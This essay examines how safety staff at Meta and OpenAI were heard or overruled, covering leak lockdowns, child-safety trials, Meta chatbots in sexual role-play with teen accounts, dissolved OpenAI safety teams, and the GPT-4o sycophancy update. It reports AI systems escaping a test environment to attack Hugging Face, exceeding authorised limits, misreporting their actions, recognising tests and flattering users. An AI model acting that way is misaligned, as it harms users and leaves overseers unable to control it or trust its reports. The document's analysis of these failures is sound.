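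That November, the legal and communications departments withdrew two recorded talks from an internal research summit because they feared leaks. One talk described efforts to combat hate speech and bullying, according to The Verge Today's *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021). Haugen could read so much because staff shared their work widely. The new caution made another leak less likely, but it also meant an engineer might never learn what a colleague had found about bullying.

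Lawyers also became part of the process. Zuckerberg had marked his email "privileged and confidential", a label that can keep correspondence with lawyers out of court. In October 2026, after a judge rejected Meta's claim of privilege, notes from an internal meeting became public. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes a company that wanted academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist who blames social media for declining mental health, while it rebuffed internal efforts to study the subject. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, cautions against suspecting Haidt's academic critics on this basis. Odgers and the statistician Andrew Gelman, who an executive apparently hoped would write a critical article, both say Meta never approached them about it.

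Outsiders also lost a source of information in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool it owned that let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading. Its replacement is open to academic and non-profit researchers who apply, but not to most newsrooms. The leak was at most one of the causes, since the closure came almost three years later and CrowdTangle had already embarrassed the company before the leak.

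### Children in virtual reality

The most serious allegations about later research concern Meta's virtual reality headsets. In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former researchers, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children. Sattizahn said that a teenager in Germany told researchers adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality, and that a manager ordered the recording and notes deleted. Improve the News' *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research* summarises further allegations that the company reframed studies to obscure risks and stopped collecting data that showed young children using the product.

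Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual and augmented reality since the start of 2022. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, explained deletions by saying that privacy rules require a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn (2025) replied in writing that those rules apply only if researchers collect data directly from such children or collect information that identifies them, and that neither had happened.

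Who is right about the law depends partly on what the recordings contained. But even if Meta had to delete a recording, it could presumably have kept an anonymous note that a child under ten had received sexual advances. A safety team would need that fact far more than the child's name. The 180 studies are evidence that Meta did not stop research altogether, but they don't show whether researchers were allowed to ask the questions most likely to produce bad news.

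### The trials of 2026

Two juries found against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes both cases. In a lawsuit brought by the state of New Mexico, the jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in her harm. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

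American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds and automatic playback. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July. The company argues that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google also planned to appeal, and Meta has said it will appeal in New Mexico.

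Internal papers were central to this litigation. New Mexico's lawyers obtained Zuckerberg's email about research, and argued that disclosing the harms Meta had found would have corrected its misleading claims of safety. In a separate federal case, the school districts are relying on Project Mercury, and a judge has refused to rule for the companies before trial on one Kentucky district's claims. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) takes its title from one of the embarrassing documents in the California cases. Juries don't give reasons, so no one can know how much any single study influenced the two verdicts.

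The sums are small for Meta so far. The New Mexico penalty is less than a day and a half of Meta's 2021 revenue. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and if 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much as Kaley did, the total would be $12 billion.

### The cost of writing a harm down

Zuckerberg had a point about Apple, because a company that studies a harm creates a record that its opponents can use to prove it knew. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the school districts' main brief, devotes about 65 pages to Meta's conduct and between 34 and 39 pages each to the conduct of TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Meta's size and the 2021 leak explain some of the difference, but the plaintiffs would also have had less to quote if Meta had written less down.

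Avoiding such research doesn't fully protect a company, though. The same brief accuses Snap of "willful blindness". Zuckerberg thought Snap was among the companies that did less of this research, yet it still settled Kaley's case before the trial. Negligence also depends on what a company *should* have known, so a firm that avoids studying an obvious danger can still be found negligent.

A finding is most damaging when the company does nothing about it. If Instagram had found that a filter upset girls and removed the filter, the study would have helped its defence. The threat of lawsuits should therefore encourage companies to accept their researchers' proposals as well as to avoid research. But no company can accept every proposal. One that investigates 50 possible harms will decide against fixing some, occasionally for good reasons, and each refusal may look callous when a lawyer reads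 it to a jury years later. Investigating fewer harms is easier than explaining those refusals.

Limits on running studies or showing them to colleagues hurt safety staff more than they hurt other employees, because safety staff lose much of their ability to persuade anyone. Good data probably helped Facebook's integrity teams keep the ban on recommending civic groups.

It is harder to say how much research the leak itself prevented, because nobody outside the company has a count of sensitive studies before and after 2021. Project Mercury began and apparently ended before Haugen copied anything, and Meta says it still studies teenagers' well-being. The leak also let outsiders check findings that Facebook had withheld from senators who requested its research a month earlier. A legal duty to study risks, which some later laws impose, would weaken the incentive to avoid research, because a company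 could no longer gain an advantage by doing less of it than its competitors.

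## Meta's AI chatbots and its own safety staff

Meta's chatbots were a new kind of product for its safety staff, though the chief executive was the same. Integrity staff had mostly argued about how widely Facebook should spread users' posts, but with chatbots, staff could object to what Meta's own software wrote to children.

In November 2023, Meta broke up the team it had employed to study the harm its AI might do. A few months later, it released the chatbots that safety staff objected to most.

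### What the Responsible AI team could study

The team began in April 2018, soon after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, wanted someone to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. He chose Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built some of Facebook's first software for targeting adverts and later joined OpenAI. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, reported that the scandal made Quiñonero Candela question whether to stay. He decided he would do more good by helping Facebook change than by resigning, which is an example of the inside-influence theory.

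The team started with five people. One early idea was to hide comments that expressed extreme views unless a reader chose to see them. Members also hoped the team would one day be able to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines, but they got little money or support. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela in September 2018, three weeks after Donald Trump promoted the slogan #StopTheBias against technology companies, which he accused of suppressing conservatives. Zuckerberg asked what Quiñonero Candela had learned about bias in Facebook's moderation software and made AI bias the team's priority. The team then got more staff and money.

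An algorithm is biased in this sense if it discriminates against some groups of users, for example by showing housing adverts to white people but not to minorities. The work on bias was worth doing, since Facebook had checked almost none of its thousands of models for it. A spokesperson denied that the company had chosen to work on bias to protect its growth or prepare for regulation.

Quiñonero Candela's team never had a mandate to work on how ranking spread misinformation. He said that this was a job for other teams and that his own could not study everything. Hao's report that no other team had the job either goes too far, because the documents Haugen copied show integrity staff proposing changes to ranking in 2019 and 2020. Still, Facebook had assigned one of the people who knew its algorithms best to a different problem.

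A narrow mandate can have much the same effect as overruling staff, because a team that studies only bias will never produce a finding about misinformation that an executive has to reject. Hao also found that staff elsewhere in the company learned to give up early on any project that met resistance, because their pay and performance reviews depended on completing projects.

Even on bias, the team could only advise. It built a tool, Fairness Flow, that compares a model's accuracy across groups, but product teams did not have to use it. In its guidance, the team rejected the standard that a model should affect both political sides equally. A former researcher told Hao that Joel Kaplan's policy staff had insisted on that standard and once used it to block a medical misinformation detector that had reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Kaplan's spokesperson denied any pattern of such behaviour.

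### The break-up in November 2023

Meta had already disbanded another group, Responsible Innovation, which considered ethical problems with Meta's products. Fortune (2022) connected that decision to cost-cutting as profits fell. Meta split up the Responsible AI team for a different reason. It wanted to put more resources into generative AI, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Most members moved to the generative AI team and some to the unit that runs AI infrastructure.

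A spokesperson quoted by Startup Daily said that Meta would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development". Facebook said something similar when it dispersed Civic Integrity in 2020, and both statements could be true. Specialists may well do more good working alongside the people who build a product, but they then report to managers whose main job is to launch it.

This break-up is a poor explanation for the chatbot problems. There is no sign that the Responsible AI team had worked on chatbots' conversations with teenagers, and Meta still had child safety staff, who objected in writing.

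### Zuckerberg's objection to cautious chatbots

Meta offers an official assistant, Meta AI, and characters with their own personalities, many of which users create with Meta's tools. The company was strict about sexual conversation at first. A 2023 competition at Defcon, a hacker conference, found that Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke into misbehaving than rival chatbots, but also more boring.

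Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset about the team playing it too safe, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Meta loosened its rules and made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play, despite staff warnings that adults could have sexual conversations with characters presented as minors, and that real minors could have them with bots. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards, and this part of the account relies on unnamed employees.

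The product staff had hoped that people would use the characters to plan holidays or get help with homework. Most people used them for companionship, often romantic. In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg complained that managers were still building humanlike features too slowly. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees familiar with the remark.

### What safety staff asked for in 2024

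New Mexico's lawyers obtained internal messages about these arguments for their case against Meta, and the messages became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create under-18 romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these characters because the characters sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, worried in an email that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions.

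The table combines these messages with The Wall Street Journal's account of what staff proposed.

| Staff proposal | Zuckerberg's reported decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop adults having romantic role-play with characters under 18 | Agreed, February 2024 | Such characters were still available in April 2025 |
| Keep minors away from sexual role-play | Agreed to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, February 2024 | Meta AI still engaged in it with accounts registered to 13-year-olds in January 2025 |
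| Let parents turn the chatbots off | Refused by March 2024 | Meta announced controls over the characters in October 2025 |
| Limit companionship bots to older teenagers | Refused at first, but in late 2024 barred registered teen accounts from user-created bots | Meta AI stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over |

According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations. He also wanted the company to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship".

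Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. The evidence on parental controls is especially indirect. An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for them, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". A product manager who wants to end an argument has an obvious reason to cite the chief executive, so this is weaker evidence than Anna Stepanov's memo of April 2020, because Stepanov had briefed Zuckerberg herself. Still, the message fits what other employees told the Journal about him, and if it is accurate, he overruled the safety staff on parental controls.

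Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico of cherry-picking. He said, correctly, that even these documents show Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit bots from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. Neither instruction seems to have had much effect. Reuters does not report an answer from Stone on parental controls.

Safety staff lobbied for a long time and persuaded more senior executives to support them, and in late 2024 Zuckerberg approved a restriction he had resisted. This happened before the Journal began its tests, so staff evidently could win this kind of argument from inside the company.

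### Why agreed limits did not hold

When Facebook changes the weight of a reaction in its ranking formula, the software applies the new weight to every post. A rule for a chatbot is less dependable because the model may not follow it. One Meta employee wrote that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even if the user said they were 13. The Journal found the same in hundreds of test conversations. Meta AI often refused or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

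A chatbot that refused 95 per cent of attempts to start a sexual conversation would still give little protection against a persistent teenager. If each attempt were independent, a teenager who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Meta called the Journal's testing so "manufactured" that the use it described was hypothetical. The tests can't show how many children had such conversations. But some of the characters were openly presented as sexualised schoolchildren. The Journal gave Meta transcripts from one of them in February 2025, and that character was still available two months later, which technical difficulty can't explain.

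It doesn't fully explain the assistant's behaviour either. After the Journal presented its findings, Meta made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, and this version refused to go beyond kissing. Meta could presumably have built it when staff first raised the problem.

### The content standards

In August 2025 Reuters revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages with guidelines for staff and contractors on what chatbots could acceptably write. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children but barred bots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

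According to the Reuters report carried by Dawn as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. He said the company already prohibited such conversations but had enforced the ban inconsistently.

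The document separated acceptable from unacceptable descriptions of children and gave examples of each, so someone had thought about where the limit should be. It also fitted the exception for romantic role-play that Meta had made after Defcon. The passages look more like the result of that decision than a mistake that reviewers missed in a long document.

The approvals suggest that safety failures do not always come from executives overruling staff who object. The chief ethicist may have agreed with the rules, or the reviewers may have thought that Zuckerberg had already settled the matter. Either way, an ethics specialist's approval of the policy did not protect children here.

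Meta's changes were limited at first. Stone said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and Meta declined to release the new version of the standards. The standards had also allowed Meta AI to write an argument that black people are less intelligent than white people, and Meta had no comment on this.

### Restrictions after publicity

Meta then announced further limits for teenagers. It trained its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them, and to avoid romantic conversation. In October 2025 it promised tools that would give parents more control over the characters and more information about how teenagers used AI.

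On 23 January 2026 Meta went further and said it would temporarily stop teenagers worldwide from using AI characters. An update to its *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) explained that it was building a new version to give people "an even better experience". *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) noted that the announcement came days before the New Mexico trial. A company can build a new version without withdrawing the old one, so the stated reason does not really explain the pause. It is also unclear how many characters teenagers could still use when the pause was announced, because Zuckerberg had reportedly approved a restriction on user-created bots in late 2024.

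The pause covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software suspected of being teenagers, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. It did not cover the Meta AI assistant, to which Meta has added protections more gradually. Since July 2026, Meta has alerted parents in four countries who use its supervision tools when a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October, it began showing parents the topics their children raise in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

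Parents therefore got some of what staff had requested, but more than a year and a half after the reported refusal. New Mexico later won court-ordered reforms, but those listed in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) do not mention chatbots, so they cannot account for these changes.

Most of the known restrictions followed press reports or came shortly before a trial, but that may be partly because outsiders rarely hear about safeguards that staff add before launch. In February 2026, for example, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on a product that Meta never released. If Meta held it back because of the test results, its testing worked as intended.

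### How closely the case matches Facebook's

Meta made decisions much as it had before. Staff identified a harm early, the most important disputes reached Zuckerberg, and he reportedly wanted weaker limits than they did. As with the emergency measures of 2020, staff had more success when other senior people were also worried.

His reasons were somewhat different. In April 2020 he had objected to a material loss of MSI, which Facebook could measure in an experiment. The chatbots were not yet very popular, so restricting them would have reduced existing use only slightly. He seems to have feared missing a new market, as he thought he had with short videos. That fear is harder for safety staff to answer, because no experiment can show how restricting a new product will affect its popularity in five years.

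Another difference is that Clegg, the head of global policy, shared the safety staff's concern. In the Facebook cases, the public policy team often blocked safety proposals, and Kaplan usually prevailed. Clegg's objection does not appear to have changed the company's approach at the time, which suggests that the policy team's earlier power depended heavily on Zuckerberg agreeing with it.

Meta also had a weaker free-speech defence for its chatbots than for its users' posts. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor quoted by Dawn, distinguished between letting a user post troubling material and producing it. Stopping Meta's assistant from flirting with a 13-year-old doesn't reduce any person's audience, as wrongly demoting a Facebook post does. The appeal to choice has some force for adults who want racier conversations, but it didn't justify refusing parents a way to turn the chatbots off.

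### What one company can show about others

The disputes at Facebook didn't fade when Meta built a product that doesn't rank posts, so the design of the feed wasn't their only cause. At least part of the cause lies in how Meta makes decisions or in pressures it shares with other technology companies.

Meta's record alone is not enough to show which of those explanations is right, but comparing the company with its competitors helps a little. The Wall Street Journal found that Meta was unique among its top peers in offering a full range of social interaction, including romantic role-play. Its policy on role-play with characters of high-school age also appeared looser than the policies for Google's and OpenAI's free services. Those companies were competing for many of the same users, so competition did not force Meta's choices. But smaller start-ups were already selling far more explicit companions,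 so Meta was not the least careful company in the market.

Outsiders could also check the harm in this case. A reporter could open an account as a 13-year-old, talk to the bot and publish the result, which gave Meta's safety staff outside support even when they lost an argument. Staff who worry about what a future model might do can't point reporters to a similar test, so Meta's chatbots are poor evidence of how often a company would listen to them.

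## OpenAI's long-term safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had several teams preparing for AI systems more capable than today's. It closed three of them between May 2024 and February 2026, and many of the people who led its safety work have left.

OpenAI's case looks a lot like Facebook's, but outsiders have few internal documents from OpenAI and rely mostly on resignation statements and unnamed sources. Until May 2024, departing staff also risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. People who resign tend to explain why they were unhappy without naming a particular decision. In some cases managers may have overruled staff on a specific proposal, but in others they withheld a resource or reassigned people.

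### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the capacity of the chips that train and run AI models, and researchers need it for almost any serious experiment.

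*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but higher-ups routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

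OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Superalignment lasted about ten months, so OpenAI could have given it very little and still claimed to be on schedule. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent. That would fit the slowest schedule, but few people who read the announcement can have understood the promise that way.

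OpenAI's original announcement promised 20 per cent of compute in the same sentence that introduced the new team. In the summer of 2024, after US senators asked about the promise, OpenAI wrote that it was still upholding it, but described it as covering safety work across the whole company. OpenAI may have reached 20 per cent by counting other teams' work, but it published no figures to confirm this.

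These refusals resemble Haugen's complaint about understaffed teams more than Zuckerberg's decision in April 2020. Superalignment asked for the means to do research, not for OpenAI to change or delay a product, so by the definition used here OpenAI withheld a resource and did not overrule the team. Like the narrow mandate of Facebook's Responsible AI team, the refusals may still have kept awkward findings from reaching an executive. But chips were scarce, and other research teams presumably wanted more too. Kahn does not report how often managers refused those teams' flex requests, which would help to show whether OpenAI put safety last or every team was short of chips.

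### The resignations of May 2024

In November 2023 Sutskever and other directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned after five days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting compute then became worse, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble had existed from the start.

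Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Sutskever did not publicly criticise OpenAI's approach to safety, but Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point". He didn't name a product that OpenAI should have held back or a safeguard that it had refused. He still thought other people could change OpenAI from inside. Goldman (2024) quotes his parting message to employees, in which he told them they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

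OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with more emphasis on models under development than on theories about future ones.

This view is reasonable, since researchers can learn from a real model whether a safeguard works. But the first model to defeat a safeguard might also be the first one capable of doing great damage. The view is also a poor explanation for refusing compute to Superalignment, which ran experiments as well as doing theory. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and its more ambitious ideas needed more chips.

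Others left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a person, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI did not comment. His estimate doesn't show why each person left, but losing nearly half of a small group in a few months must have disrupted its work.

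### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved his team's members to other groups. In his farewell post, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready.

Brundage wanted more freedom to publish than OpenAI allowed, and thought he had already told its executives and board much of what he had to say. He did not accuse the company of rejecting a particular recommendation. OpenAI said it supported his choice to do policy research outside the industry, where he could have a wider effect. A colleague who had worked closely with him left soon afterwards and wrote that, with Brundage and the team gone, she could do more for safe AGI from outside.

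Some commentators concluded that executives had stopped listening to Brundage. They may have been right, but no refused proposal is on record to confirm it. Advisers are unusually easy to ignore because executives can take no action on a memo without rejecting it, whereas a team that wants to change a product needs approval and will eventually get a yes or a no. The limits on publishing come closer to overruling him, although they concerned what he could tell outsiders, not what OpenAI built.

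Steven Adler, who had led safety research for product launches, left at about the same time. He blamed competition more than he blamed any executive. Nolan reported that Adler wrote that even a lab that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would face rivals who could "cut corners to catch up". If he was right, replacing OpenAI's managers with more cautious ones would help less than one might hope. Zuckerberg had more freedom at Facebook in 2020 because his position was secure.

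The Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, both to employees and to the public. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that the company disbanded the team in February 2026. OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation, moved the handful of members to other teams and made Achiam its chief futurist. The team had no role in testing models or approving launches, although the headline makes it sound like a safeguard. Its closure looks like only a reorganisation, though it left OpenAI with one fewer group dedicated to promoting its mission.

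### The reorganisation and departures of 2026

The changes in the summer of 2026 affected people much closer to launch decisions. In July, Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, left during a restructuring. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) says the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke, at first as interim head.

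The Financial Times reported that OpenAI shut down its Preparedness team at the end of that month. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. Aleksander Madry led it until OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier run Facebook's Responsible AI team, stopped leading it in the spring of 2025.

OpenAI denied the report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. CTech reported that Brockman described the change as integrating safety more deeply into development. The two sides largely agree on who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. Facebook had a similar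 argument with its critics after it broke up Civic Integrity.

The new arrangement could work well because Glaese can settle a disagreement between a safety researcher and a model developer without persuading another department. But if she sides with the developer, Altman and the board may never hear of the dispute. The timing also looked bad, because a few weeks earlier OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That would be a strange time to want fewer people looking at catastrophic risk as a whole, though the reorganisation could be read as a response to the failure.

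Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left in July. By August, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Bakalar had been in the job for less than a year.

Brockman publicly described that summer's departures as a change in corporate focus, but the remarks Axios quoted were about replacing the chief revenue officer. An unnamed source called the exits an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Neither account explains much about why the safety leaders in particular left. But the former chief operating officer and several other business executives left around the same time, so the departures are weak evidence of a dispute about safety. Nobody has connected Heidecke's, Bakalar's or Achiam's exit to a specific proposal that OpenAI refused.

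### David Robinson's complaint

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic at the start of October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

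Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thought this approach had become too dangerous now that models were so capable, and cited the models that had gone rogue during testing. He wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also warned that models were getting better at recognising tests and might behave differently after release. That would undermine the safety reports he had overseen, since they depend on tests.

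David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the speed of their work. "The culture is broken," he said in an interview described in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it would keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

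Robinson did not describe an executive overruling him, which may make his criticism more worrying. At Facebook, staff could identify who refused a remedy, and someone else might have approved it. If OpenAI's failures come from thousands of hurried decisions by well-meaning people, better executives would not be enough to fix them. But a complaint about culture is hard to test, and OpenAI's list of improvements doesn't really address it.

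### What safety staff obtained

The Preparedness Framework, first released in December 2023, is probably the most important thing OpenAI's safety staff got the company to adopt. The April 2025 revision set thresholds for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. For instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it.

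An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether to launch and can accept or reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to announce this publicly.

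California law has made the framework somewhat more binding. Since January 2026 the state has required large developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is small for OpenAI, and the company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons. Even so, Facebook's integrity staff had no comparable law behind them, so nobody could have fined the company for switching off a break-glass measure early.

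OpenAI also publishes safety reports with its major models, describing how it tested them and what it found. These reports give outsiders the kind of information that Facebook's staff could usually share only by leaking it, but they don't guarantee that the testing was thorough. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The company responded by citing its updated framework. One former employee complained that, even from inside the company, it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had followed through.

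### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

In late September 2026, days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

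OpenAI gave up a flagship launch because its staff found a danger. The public record on Facebook contains nothing quite like this; the restrictions Facebook adopted in 2020 applied only around products that it kept running. OpenAI's 2025 framework set thresholds for three capabilities, and the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra fell outside those three, so the company seems to have applied a broader standard than that version required.

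However, safety and profit conflicted less here than they did over the News Feed, because few customers want an assistant that deceives them and acts without permission. OpenAI also had other new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). After the attack on Hugging Face, a second incident would have been especially damaging. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff considered dangerous.

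### Who controls OpenAI

Unlike Facebook's integrity staff, who had nobody to appeal to above Zuckerberg, OpenAI's staff have a higher authority to appeal to, at least on paper. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business. The business is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares at the time of the restructuring, but it can appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

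The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the corporation's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when deciding safety and security questions.

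This power is much stronger than any Facebook's integrity teams could call on, but it has limits. The committee depends on staff and executives to tell it about problems. When the new structure began, most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board, so an appeal from one board to the other would mostly reach the same people. Reports attribute the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI's own researchers, so its cancellation doesn't show that the committee will use its power.

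The events of November 2023 give reason to doubt that legal power would be enough. The nonprofit's board had the authority to fire Altman, but it could not make the decision last. Most employees threatened to quit if he did not return. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that their shares stood to be worth millions of dollars if the company kept growing. The directors had fired him over governance rather than a particular launch, but a committee that stopped an important model might face the same revolt.

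Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI was reshaping its leadership ahead of an expected stock market listing. A listed company has to disclose serious risks to investors, which could make some safety problems public. But if the committee moved to halt a launch, outside shareholders expecting growth would join employees in wanting it to go ahead.

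## Warnings about ChatGPT as a consumer product

OpenAI's long-term safety teams mostly worried about models that did not exist yet, but other employees objected to the version of ChatGPT that hundreds of millions of people were already using. These disputes are closer to Facebook's, because OpenAI could measure how users responded to a change and had to weigh those measurements against the objections of staff who disliked it.

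### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

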